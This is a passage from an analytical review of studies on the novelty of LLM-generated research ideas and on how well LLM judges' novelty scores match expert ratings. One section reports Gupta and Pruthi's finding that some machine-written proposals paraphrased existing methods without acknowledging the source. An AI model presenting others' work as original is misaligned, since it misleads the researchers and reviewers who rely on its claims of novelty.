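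Human ideas finished with higher scores on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. The organizers ended one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent parts of the method.

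The effectiveness scores fell because reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the experiments would succeed, while reviewers of the finished projects could look at the results. Some proposal reviewers wrote that their opinion depended on this assumption. Reviewers of the finished projects also raised problems that the first group had rarely mentioned, such as missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs.

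Some AI ideas lost features that reviewers had liked. Six originally included evaluations by experts or native speakers, which the participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. A reviewer had praised one of these evaluations as a possible major contribution. But the drop in scores remained when Si and colleagues excluded all six ideas.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because a method doesn't become less new when it fails. A vague proposal may leave room for the reader's imagination, whereas working code shows how much the method resembles existing techniques. Reviewers also had more time to notice the resemblance in the finished projects, since they spent 53 minutes on each review, compared with 32 in the first study. Alternatively, weak results may have put reviewers off and lowered all their scores, including novelty. The human ideas kept both their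 effectiveness and their novelty scores, which fits either explanation. We can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

A novelty score given before execution therefore measures how new a plan seems to a reader who doesn't yet know how it will turn out. For AI ideas, this score was about a point higher than the novelty score for the finished project. Scores before execution also didn't predict well which ideas would succeed, since most correlations between scores before and after were weak. AI ideas rated more exciting before execution even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

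A smaller study, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), suggests that judges can prefer an untested plan to one revised in response to evidence. Li and Chen compared 26 pairs, each containing an idea as its authors had carried it out and an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the text rated the rewrite higher in 10 pairs, and the ability to search the literature didn't prevent this.

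### Experts who went looking for copies

Reviewers can also overrate an idea's novelty because they don't know the paper it repeats. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts searched for earlier work that resembled 50 machine-written research documents, rather than rating novelty as the reviewers in the first study did. When an expert reported a close match, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier paper's authors to confirm it.

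The source authors confirmed the match for 24% of the documents. These documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, without acknowledging the source. The share rises to 36% if unconfirmed matches are included. The sample included the four AI-written examples that Si, Yang and Hashimoto had drawn at random to print in their paper, and the experts traced two of them to earlier work.

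The sample was small, so 12 confirmed cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 37%. The instructions could also have made the experts too suspicious. The source authors provided a check, but they may have been quick to see their own work in somebody else's proposal.

The most important objection is that the experts didn't examine any human-written proposals. Research ideas often resemble earlier ones, so a determined expert might trace many human proposals to existing papers too. In slides about their study, Gupta and Pruthi respond that experts review human-written papers all the time, and describe searching those reviews for signs of plagiarism. But peer reviewers have to assess a whole paper and usually assume that its authors are honest, so they will miss copying that a dedicated search would find. A fair test would mix human and AI proposals and give experts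 the same instructions for both.

Gupta and Pruthi call the matches plagiarism, which is debatable because a model might arrive at a known method without copying it from any one paper. Either way, an idea that somebody has already published isn't new, so the distinction doesn't affect a novelty rating.

In 80 of the 298 reviews in the first study, reviewers linked to existing papers to explain why an idea wasn't novel. But they probably missed some close matches, which would tend to make the novelty scores too high.

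The whole novelty gap could exist because reviewers missed a modest number of AI ideas that repeated earlier work. Say 24% of the AI ideas did so and deserved a 2, but reviewers gave them the average AI score of 5.64. Correcting those scores would lower the AI average by 0.24 × 3.64, or about 0.87, to 4.77, slightly below the human average of 4.84. This is an upper estimate of the effect, because reviewers had already marked down some of the unoriginal ideas, and the human average would also fall if any human ideas repeated earlier work.

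Missed matches favor the AI ideas only if they are more common among AI ideas than human ones. They may well be, since the human ideas were easier to connect to earlier work, and reviewers could often name the technique that a human idea extended. AI ideas tended to have invented names, such as "Differential Confidence Mapping" or "Conceptual Pivot Prompting", which don't help reviewers search for similar methods under their usual names. Nobody seems to have tested whether these names raise novelty scores.

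### A narrower range of ideas

An idea can be new on its own and still follow the same pattern as hundreds of others. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for such patterns by comparing the kinds of ideas people and LLMs produce. They took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. Nine LLMs each proposed a new idea based on the titles and abstracts of those works. The human idea was the one in the published paper.

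Another LLM then sorted the ideas by motivation and by method, with seven categories for each. Its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators (an average kappa of 0.84 for motivation and 0.81 for method). The largest differences were in ideas that connect or combine existing work:

| Share of ideas | Human papers | Nine LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: connect separate bodies of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
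| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Even for the closest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35% of ideas would have needed a different motivation category to match the human distribution. For two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the main step in 34% of ideas was to "integrate" things, compared with 2% of human ideas. People more often replaced one part of an existing method (9% against 1%). Given the same background papers, the two models also wrote ideas that were more similar to each other than to the human idea.

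Letting the models reason for longer made their ideas less varied. With reasoning on, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that aimed to connect separate bodies of work rose from 50% to 71%. Giving models summaries of the full papers instead of the abstracts didn't bring their ideas closer to the human distribution either.

The study's design may explain part of the gap. The prompt asked models to find gaps across a set of papers, which may have encouraged them to connect those papers, although Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts. The human ideas also came from finished papers, after months of experiments and revision, while the models had a single attempt. As Li and Chen point out, the idea in a published paper is rarely the one its authors started with. People's first ideas may also commonly be to combine two approaches. The proposals people wrote for the 2024 study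 would be a better comparison, and some of them did combine existing techniques.

Combining existing work is a legitimate way to be novel, and the first proposal from a model that does so may deserve its novelty score. By the fiftieth, though, at least the general approach is familiar. Reviewers who see only a few proposals and score them one at a time can't tell that the model takes this approach half the time, so their scores can't account for the repetition.

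### Newer models and other fields

More recent comparisons don't show the advantage that AI ideas had in the 2024 study. But none of those described here repeats that study with newer models and a separate novelty score, and most compare the models' output with stronger human work than that study used.

The closest evidence is a blind review in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Eleven experienced reviewers assessed 96 proposals from six models and 96 papers that people published in 2026, with two reviews for each document. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored lower than the papers for contribution (45 against 54), overall quality (39 against 49) and especially expected success (50 against 71). Reviewers did not rate novelty separately. Contribution is the nearest substitute, but it also depends on how useful the work is.

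One weak model accounts for much of the gap in contribution scores. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, scored 18, while the other five models average 51, 3 points below the human papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 64, higher than the papers. Each model's average is imprecise because the review included only 16 of its proposals. The six models also didn't include the strongest ones available in late 2026. The gap in expected success is more consistent, with all six models scoring below the papers.

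Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each proposal shared its main idea with any 2026 paper. Reviewers rated the proposals without a match, which might be more original, no higher for contribution than the rest (45 in both groups) and less likely to succeed (47 against 54). Zhong and colleagues conclude that these proposals were weaker ideas rather than opportunities human researchers had overlooked.

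The reviewers probably recognized many of the AI proposals as machine-written. They judged 86% of the proposals to be AI-generated, and also suspected 39% of the human papers. In the 2024 study, experts did no better than chance at telling AI work from human work. Suspicion could have lowered the AI proposals' scores, although reviewers gave them nearly the same presentation score as the human papers (58 against 63).

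The choice of human baseline could explain much of the difference from the 2024 result. Published papers take months of work and have usually passed peer review, so they are harder to beat than ideas that researchers think up for a study. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* used a weaker baseline, with seven PhD students who had ten minutes for each idea and no internet access. LLM ideas of the same quality could easily do better than those students' ideas and worse than published papers.

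Other studies also used published work as the human comparison, or had no human comparison. Sinhahajari and colleagues found that experts preferred published authors' research questions to those written by models. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists rated only machine-written ideas.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs outside computer science, but mainly on planning. Experts devised eight physics and astronomy projects. For each project, a human researcher and three mid-2025 models each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers scored the plans on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility, but not on novelty. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. Because the experts had already supplied the central ideas,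 the result shows only that the models could turn someone else's idea into a plan about as well as a researcher in the field.

*TasteVal* (2026) suggests that very novel machine-learning experiments are rare among human experts as well as models. It sorts experiments into four classes: Tuned (routine changes such as trying different settings), Composed, Modified and Invented. A search of about 1,600 experiments from the models' most successful runs found none in the Invented class. None of the human experts' official submissions were in that class either; 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified.

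## Do LLM novelty scores track expert scores?

In most tests, LLM novelty scores track expert scores only weakly. When researchers simply ask a general-purpose LLM to rate novelty, its ranking of ideas agrees slightly with the experts' ranking, and sometimes no better than chance. LLMs are better at matching human decisions about whole papers, but those decisions depend on much besides novelty. Models trained on experts' ratings have come closer to matching expert novelty scores.

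### 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists

In the largest comparison, a survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists rated LLM-written hypotheses derived from their own papers. The researchers started with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An LLM extracted each paper's research puzzle, background facts and original hypotheses. Then 26 LLMs proposed new hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. One puzzle was why people repay group loans more reliably than individual loans, and the paper's authors hypothesized that group members watch and pressure each other.

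If the puzzle or background had given that answer away, the LLMs could have repeated it. To prevent this, Bao and colleagues took 1,000 of the authors' hypotheses, had an LLM reword each one 20 times, and measured how similar in meaning the rewordings were to the originals. Since 95% of the rewordings scored 0.82 or higher, they discarded any puzzle or background containing a sentence that scored at least 0.82 against the authors' hypothesis. They also left out arXiv, whose papers make up a large part of LLM training data.

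Each scientist received five hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how much they would like to pursue it. They first had to pass a short test on the definitions. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

The survey defined novelty relative to the background text, not the whole literature. A score of 1 meant the hypothesis rephrased the background, 5 meant it added something new but expected, and 9 meant it followed an unconventional line of reasoning.

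Novelty had little influence on which hypotheses the scientists wanted to pursue. An extra point for probability raised their willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for an extra point for novelty. A judge trained on what scientists want to work on would therefore learn mostly what they find plausible, so it matters that this survey asked about novelty separately. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the machine-written hypotheses, although they didn't rate them lower in quality.

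### Weak correlations and tied scores

Bao and colleagues gave the same definitions and scale to three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before answering. The correlation between any judge's scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 on any of the three quality dimensions. Correlations were highest for o4-mini Deep Research and for the probability dimension.

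The LLM judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists often gave very high or very low ones. Telling the judges to use 1 and 9 where appropriate raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

The researchers also built a test of 5,000 pairs of hypotheses to which the same scientist had given different scores. A judge was right if it favored the same hypothesis as the scientist.

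| Accuracy on novelty pairs | Each hypothesis scored alone | Direct choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |
| Three off-the-shelf reward models | 47–51% | not tested |
| Model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | not tested |
| Model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | not tested |

Some figures are below 50% because ties counted as wrong answers, and the bunched scores made ties common. A judge that tied on 40% of pairs and guessed on the rest would be right 30% of the time, which matches Gemini's result. If ties earned half a point, as a coin toss would on average, the same judge would score 50%.

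Asking the judges to choose directly between two hypotheses removes the ties and is a fairer test. Two of the judges did only slightly better than chance, similar to the 53.3% that the best judge scored on overall idea quality in 2024, and the third reached 61%. These results are fragile, though, because the judges' choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

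Simpler measures of novelty did no better. Bao and colleagues tried three: the number of two- and three-word phrases in the hypothesis that didn't appear in the background, the distance in meaning between the two, and how improbable the hypothesis was under a language model. All scored close to 50%. A hypothesis can use surprising words to make an obvious point, which may explain why these measures fail.

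### Training a model on scientists' choices

A *reward model* is a language model that gives a text a single score, which is higher for texts people are likely to prefer. Developers mostly use reward models to train chatbots, and the three off-the-shelf ones in the table were trained on general preferences. Bao and colleagues trained their own on the scientists' ratings, starting from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model.

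They used the Bradley–Terry method, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. If hypotheses *a* and *b* have rewards *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the predicted probability that the scientist finds *a* more novel is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

If the two hypotheses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that the scientist chooses *a* over *b* is 50%. If *a* has a reward of 2 and *b* has a reward of 1, it is 73%. Training then adjusts the model to raise the reward of the hypothesis the scientist chose relative to the other. After training on many pairs, the model can score hypotheses it has never seen.

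The researchers added a margin so that pairs the scientist had rated far apart counted for more. In the biology model, training on a pair rated 8 and 5 kept pushing their rewards apart until they differed by well over 3. Only the differences between rewards matter, so the model learns to rank ideas but can't show whether an idea deserves a 4 or a 7.

Specialist models for medicine and chemistry, which had less training data, reached 67% and 60% on novelty. A single model for all four fields got 62–63% in each field.

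It isn't clear how much of this skill is specific to novelty. When Bao and colleagues trained a model only on *probability* ratings from all four fields, it picked the more novel biology hypothesis 62% of the time, almost as often as a model trained only on novelty ratings (64%). This is puzzling because scientists tended to find hypotheses like their own both more probable and less novel. The model trained only on novelty ratings, however, did no better than chance at judging probability.

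### Is a correlation of 0.35 bad?

Each hypothesis had only one human rater, and one person's ratings are noisy. We therefore have to use another study to estimate how far experts would agree. The natural language processing researchers who rated ideas in the 2024 study agreed at about 0.25 on novelty. If these scientists were similar, a second expert's novelty ratings would correlate with the author's at about 0.25, and even a perfect judge of the experts' shared view would reach only 0.5. An LLM at 0.35 would do better than a second expert, but 0.35 is an upper limit for all three dimensions, and the judges' correlation on novelty may have been considerably lower.

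The same estimate works for pairs. If scores follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores correlate at *r* will choose the same item in 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs. This gives 58% for a second expert and 67% for a perfect judge, which is the estimated maximum. The biology model's 69% is slightly higher, possibly because the estimate is rough. Another plausible reason is that the model's prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses, so the model could predict some of that scientist's personal view as well as the view experts share.

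Bao and colleagues use a different human benchmark, the 61% rate at which one reviewer's preference between two papers matched another's in reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. This is a weak standard for novelty, because the reviewers were scoring whole papers on general merit. The comparison also favors the trained model, because different people usually reviewed the two papers, so one harsh reviewer could reverse the order. In the survey, the same scientist rated both hypotheses. The researchers call 61% a floor that a reliable model should exceed. o4-mini Deep Research had already reached 61% when choosing directly.

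The survey may also have been unusually hard for LLM judges. Scientists knew their own hypotheses, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the background. A judge that saw only the background would therefore see a machine-written hypothesis as new even if the scientist recognized it as their own idea. Each 0.1 increase in similarity to the scientist's own hypothesis, on a scale where 1 means identical text, was associated with a novelty rating about 0.3 points lower. Showing the judges the scientist's hypotheses helped in most settings, but it made the judge that searched the web less accurate on novelty. That judge could also find earlier work that the survey's definition of novelty ignored.

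The three judges were 2025 models, well behind the best models of late 2026. The survey is good evidence that asking those models for a score worked badly, but weaker evidence about what current models could do.

### A benchmark with novelty scores

Newer models have done no better on Schopf and Färber's benchmark, which uses novelty scores from ICLR reviewers in 2022 and 2023. It contains 1,381 ideas, each scored from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only papers whose reviewers' novelty scores were all within one point of each other, which left 3,535 of 6,410 papers before further checks. Random disagreement between reviewers should therefore affect this comparison less than most others.

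Their main measure is *macro-F1*. For each of the five scores, F1 combines the percentage of times the judge was right to give that score with the percentage of ideas deserving that score that received it. Macro-F1 is the average of the five F1 values, and a perfect judge gets 100. The best of seven models, GPT-5, got 17.2. None of the seven gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas that deserved it.

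This is low given the benchmark's class sizes. Picking one of the five scores at random would give a macro-F1 of about 18.5, and tossing a coin between 3 and 4 would give about 15. Several of the models scored close to 15, and they mostly answered 3 or 4.

In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) repeated the test with six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' macro-F1 ranged from 15.1 to 17.1. Gemini 3 Pro got some of the 1s and 5s right, but none of the 4s.

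Yet macro-F1 is a poor measure of how well a judge ranks ideas. A judge that scored every idea one point too high, capped at 5, would rank the ideas almost perfectly but have a macro-F1 of about 9. The benchmark includes no rank correlation, so it shows that LLMs rarely give the same score as reviewers, but not how well they rank ideas. The judges also saw only a short summary of each idea and its related work, while the reviewers had read the paper. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* also criticizes the labels as outdated scores that conferences no longer publish.

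The models' written reasons matched the experts' much more closely than their scores did. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the points reviewers made about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Both teams conclude that LLMs can find the right considerations but choose a safe middle score.

Those percentages probably overstate the agreement. An LLM had merged the reviewers' comments into one text, and Schopf and Färber dropped every idea whose comments contained a point they couldn't trace to the material the judges saw. GPT-5 also made many points that the reviewers hadn't, and a longer list of points will include more of the points someone else made.

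Schopf and colleagues had nine open models reason about each idea, then took the *hidden state*, the list of numbers a model computes internally, at the end of the reasoning. They trained a simple statistical classifier on the benchmark's 1,104 training ideas to predict the reviewers' score from those numbers. Its macro-F1 ranged from 20.0 to 25.2, higher than the same models scored with prompting or retraining.

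The researchers take this as a sign that the models' internal states reflect novelty more accurately than their answers do, but the evidence is thin. The classifier averaged 22.3 across the nine models, while random guesses made in proportion to how common each score is would get 20. When the classifier used the hidden state from the start of the reasoning, it averaged 20.0. So the reasoning seems to add only a little information about novelty.

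### Closer agreement on accept decisions

The results look better when LLMs predict whether a conference accepted a paper. The best-known example is the automated reviewer that Yamada and colleagues built for the AI Scientist, their system for producing machine-learning papers. An LLM writes five reviews under NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair and decides based on all five.

Its balanced accuracy was 69% on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024. The model might have seen those decisions in training, so the researchers also tested it on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. There it scored 66%, the same as one NeurIPS committee predicting another. But it made the opposite kind of mistake:

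| | One NeurIPS committee against another | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers it also accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Rejected papers it also rejected | 83% | 48% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 63% |

The automated reviewer separated good papers from bad ones about as well as a second committee would, but its standard for acceptance was much lower. It accepted about 66% of the papers in the 2025 sample, while the conference had accepted 44%.

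The LLM could do all of this without recognizing novelty, since weak experiments or confused writing are enough to predict many rejections. Liu and Zhai's test with the wrong related work suggests that even when an LLM appears to judge novelty well, it may only be recognizing good papers.

*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM and human scores for 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. With a basic prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2's presentation scores differed from individual reviewers' scores no more than the reviewers' scores differed from each other. On contribution, the score closest to novelty, the model differed from reviewers 1.31 times as much as they differed from each other. Much of that gap arose because the model rated contribution 0.69 points higher than the reviewers did on a four-point scale.

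For overall ratings, the rank correlation between DeepSeek-V3.2 and the average reviewer was between 0.32 and 0.42, depending on the prompt. Judging by how consistent the reviewers were with each other, the highest achievable correlation is roughly 0.8. Qin and colleagues also trained SciBERT, a small and much older language model, on the ratings of other papers from the same conference, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61. As in the survey of scientists, a small model trained on experts' ratings did better than a much larger one that was only given instructions. SciBERT may have learned which topics and styles ICLR reviewers liked that year, which would help it predict ratings even if it couldn't judge novelty well.

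*InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest agreement on novelty itself. Its system searches papers, websites and code, then has an LLM score each idea as five reviewers with different backgrounds. On 217 ideas taken from ICLR and NeurIPS papers, the system predicted acceptance correctly 76% of the time, against 41% for the same LLM with a plain step-by-step prompt. Human experts scored 60 of the ideas for clarity, novelty, feasibility, validity and significance, and the system's scores correlated with theirs above 0.5 on all five.

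InnoEval's correlation of about 0.5 is well above the 0.35 in the survey of scientists, but its test was easier. Qiao and colleagues deliberately sampled everything from rejected papers to conference highlights, and a wide range of quality makes agreement easier, whereas the survey's judges had to separate five machine-written answers to the same question. With only 60 ideas, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. And if both the experts and the system gave good papers high scores for everything, their novelty scores would correlate even if neither had looked closely at novelty. Checking whether the correlation holds among accepted papers alone would help show whether overall quality explains it.

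### Scores, citations and unusual combinations

The weakest agreement comes from *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025), which collected human ratings for 28,033 papers and had five open-weight models rate the ideas from the title, keywords and abstract. The highest correlation with the human ratings was 0.15, and Llama 3.3 70B's was practically zero. Another human reviewer would probably correlate with those ratings at about 0.3 or 0.4, so noise in them can't explain figures this low.

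Nine models then read the full papers and gave average scores between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10. Their scores differed from the human scores by 4.5 to 6.2 points on average for papers that humans had given 3 or less, and by a point or less for papers that humans had given at least 7. A judge that gave every paper an 8 would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the models were better at recognizing good papers.

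Akella and colleagues also tested whether the models had noticed something that the reviewers missed, by comparing both sets of scores with the citations that a subset of the papers received over the following five years. The correlation with citations was 0.14 for the reviewers' scores and 0.21 for those of the best model, gpt-oss-120b. But the papers had received these citations before the models came out, so the models may have learned from their training data which papers became well known.

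Akella and colleagues compared the ratings with a novelty measure based on how unusual a paper's combination of cited sources is. The correlation was −0.10 for human ratings and between 0.04 and 0.10 for most models' ratings. In the original version of this measure, higher values mean more conventional combinations. If Akella and colleagues kept that direction, the reviewers slightly favored unusual papers and the models slightly favored conventional ones. Their separate measure of conventionality fits this reading, with a correlation of −0.13 for humans and 0.05 to 0.15 for the models. If they reversed the scale, the novelty result means the opposite. Either way, the correlations are so small that these ratings would be almost useless for finding novel papers.

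## Do LLM judges overrate machine-written work?

LLM judges often score machine-written research higher than people do, but there is little evidence that they do so because a machine wrote it. Two studies found that LLMs preferred machine-written questions or papers while people leaned toward the human-written ones, but both studies' designs probably exaggerated the gap. Later work on conference papers suggests that LLM reviewers are lenient toward weak papers and mark down hesitant wording, whether the author is a person or a machine.

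An LLM judge overrates machine-written work only if experts would rate the same work lower. A high score alone doesn't show this, since experts also gave AI ideas higher novelty scores than human ideas in the 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto.

### Research questions from 746 papers

The most direct test of novelty judgments is RQ-Bench, a benchmark that uses research questions. To build it, Sinhahajari and colleagues started with about 200,000 computer science preprints from January 2025 to April 2026. They kept only papers that were in the most-cited tenth of their subfield and that a conference or journal had also published.

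LLMs then identified the questions behind each paper by picking out the earlier works that had most influenced it and listing the gaps in those works that it addressed. Gemini 3.1 Pro used this information to write 1,434 "authors' questions" for 746 papers. Human checkers looked at 50 of the questions and agreed every time that the paper addressed the question.

Six models read the same earlier works and proposed five questions each. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. The judges first saw each question alone, then the authors' question alongside one model's five. An LLM had also worded the authors' questions, so a preference for machine-written prose can't easily explain a difference in scores.

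The strongest model was GPT-5.5. When the judges scored each question separately, its best question beat the authors' question on non-obviousness in 44.5% of cases with Gemini as judge and 43.3% with DeepSeek, and most of the rest were ties. When the judges compared the two questions side by side, those figures rose to 79.3% and 53.3%.

Two experts then compared questions from 50 cases in machine learning and natural language processing. They judged only non-obviousness, used the same rubric as the LLMs, and didn't know where the questions came from.

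| | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Tie | Authors' question less obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 30% | 18% |

Sinhahajari and colleagues call the judges' high scores a "novelty mirage" and conclude that LLM judges are not yet reliable enough to assess the novelty of research questions.

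### One question against five

The experts and the LLM judges made different comparisons. Each expert compared the authors' question with one from GPT-5.5, chosen as the best of its five. Each LLM judge scored all six questions, and GPT-5.5 won if any of its five scored higher than the authors' question.

If all six questions were equally good and ties were impossible, the authors' question would come top one time in six, and one of GPT-5.5's would beat it the other 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% is therefore close to what a judge with no preference would produce. An expert with no preference would choose GPT-5.5's single question only 50% of the time.

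When several questions tie for first place, the credit can be split among them. A judge with no preference would then give the authors' question 17% of first places. The judges' results are ranges because a tie can involve anything from two to six questions. On the 50 cases, Gemini gave the authors' question 10–13% of first places and DeepSeek gave it 23–33%. Gemini seemed to favor GPT-5.5's questions, but DeepSeek, if anything, favored the authors'.

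The same calculation for the whole benchmark gives 10–15% with Gemini as judge and 14–27% with DeepSeek. Against the weakest model, Qwen3-30B, the authors' questions took 43–50% of first places from Gemini and 34–48% from DeepSeek. Neither judge consistently preferred machine-generated questions. Gemini didn't clearly favor its own questions, since the authors' questions took 15–21% of first places against them.

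We can also estimate how often each expert would have picked the authors' question from all six. If we split ties evenly, Expert 1 chose the authors' question in 41 of 50 cases, or odds of about 4.6 to 1. If the same odds applied against each of GPT-5.5's five questions, the authors' question would come first 4.6 / (4.6 + 5) of the time, or 48%. For Expert 2, the odds were about 1.4 to 1, which gives 22%.

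| | Authors' question's share of first places among six |
|---|---|
| Expert 1 (estimate) | 48% |
| Expert 2 (estimate) | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23–33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10–13% |
| No preference | 17% |

This cuts the average gap between experts and judges from about 50 percentage points to between 12 and 19, so the format could explain about two-thirds of the gap or slightly more. Expert 2 and DeepSeek no longer disagree much.

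The estimate assumes that the question the experts saw was typical of GPT-5.5's five. If the experts would also have considered it the best of the five, the adjustment is too large and more of the gap is real. But the selection apparently relied on the LLM judges' scores. In one example that the paper prints in full, the experts saw the question that ranked highest in the side-by-side scoring. The judges' choices agreed so little with the experts' that the judges' favorite may have been no better than average by the experts' standards.

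In the paper, experts and LLM judges picked the same winner in only 22–40% of cases. These low figures mostly reflect how often each rater chose GPT-5.5, rather than judges reversing the experts' order. For example, Expert 1 and Gemini agreed in 22% of cases, but two raters choosing at random in the same proportions would have agreed in about 19%. Agreement was only 2–4 points above chance in all four expert–judge pairings, compared with about 10 points for the two experts, who agreed in 60% of cases.

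The judges were almost no help in predicting which of the authors' questions an expert would find less obvious. Gemini also rated GPT-5.5's questions more highly than either expert did. This evidence comes from only two experts, and Expert 2 had no clear preference. Ignoring ties, that expert's split was 28 to 19, which chance alone could easily produce (p ≈ 0.24).

### Why the experts called the questions narrow

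The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and looked like small changes to the earlier work. In one example, the earlier work was the paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The authors asked how to use AlphaZero's kind of tree search when training language models to reason. GPT-5.5 asked how to modify AlphaZero to learn to play shogi well under a particular rule about kings entering enemy territory. Both experts found the authors' question less obvious, but both LLM judges chose GPT-5.5's.

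Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to measure narrowness by text similarity, using two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. GPT-5.5's questions were less similar to the earlier work than the authors' questions were, the opposite of what we would expect if narrow questions stay close to earlier work. For questions based on a single earlier paper, the average similarity to that paper's contributions was 0.59 for GPT-5.5's questions and 0.61 for the authors' with one embedding model, and 0.46 and 0.54 with the other.

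The AlphaZero example suggests why this failed. The rule about kings is a detail far from AlphaZero's main contributions, so a question about it may look distant from the paper. A broad question about tree search and reinforcement learning looks close because it uses the paper's central terms.

The researchers also had the two judges score "source-boundedness" from 0 to 3. A question gets 0 if it concerns a broader problem and 3 if it directly tests or modifies the earlier paper's own method or results. They again compared the authors' question with the best of each model's five, in this case the one with the lowest score. GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 1.17 and the authors' questions averaged 0.47. In the side-by-side comparison, Gemini rated GPT-5.5's best question as more source-bound than the authors' in 76% of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 60%. This is much stronger evidence than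 the novelty comparison, because the generated questions did worse even though only the best of five was counted.

But the prompt encouraged narrow questions by instructing the models to be specific and not to introduce themes from outside the papers provided. The researchers who wrote the published papers could draw on everything else they had read.

When Sinhahajari and colleagues removed these instructions, the average source-boundedness of Gemini's broadest questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the authors' questions. As judge, Gemini also rated the new questions lower on originality (1.90 instead of 2.39) and non-obviousness (1.46 instead of 1.81). The researchers infer that LLM judges mistake narrowness for novelty. Alternatively, broad questions may really be more obvious, since more people would think of them.

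In 50 new cases, the two experts still preferred the authors' questions 62% and 56% of the time, so narrowness can't be the only thing they disliked. The paper reports that one expert's first-round choices matched the judges' source-boundedness scores in 72–76% of cases. But that expert and the judges both favored the authors' questions so often that we would expect 66–71% agreement by chance. The other expert's agreement with the judges was slightly below chance. The experts' comments are better evidence that narrowness mattered to them.

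### LLM reviewers and LLM-written papers

A similar disagreement appears for whole papers, although here the scores measure overall quality, not novelty. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which LLMs both wrote and reviewed papers. The researchers took 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics. An LLM system then generated a paper from each submission's keywords, using DeepSeek-R1 to devise the idea and DeepSeek-V3 to write the text. To save time, the system had the model predict the results of experiments instead of running them.

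DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed all 200 papers, playing three reviewers, the authors replying to them, and an area chair. A paper needed an average score of 6 for acceptance. In a separate test on 100 human-written papers, this setup predicted ICLR's decisions with 74% accuracy. That test was fairly easy, because the rejected papers had scores of 4 or lower and the accepted ones had scores of 6 or higher.

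The LLM-written papers averaged 6.21 and the human-written ones 5.94. The difference is small, but many papers scored near the threshold, so 78% of the LLM-written papers passed, compared with 49% of the human-written ones. In pairs of papers that shared keywords, the LLM-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human-written paper 26%. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also gave the LLM-written papers higher average scores on a subset of the topics.

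For the human check, Li and colleagues selected the 15 pairs in which the LLM-written paper had the largest lead. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing who had written the papers. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 verdicts (56.7%) and the LLM-written one in 10 (33.3%), with 3 ties. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

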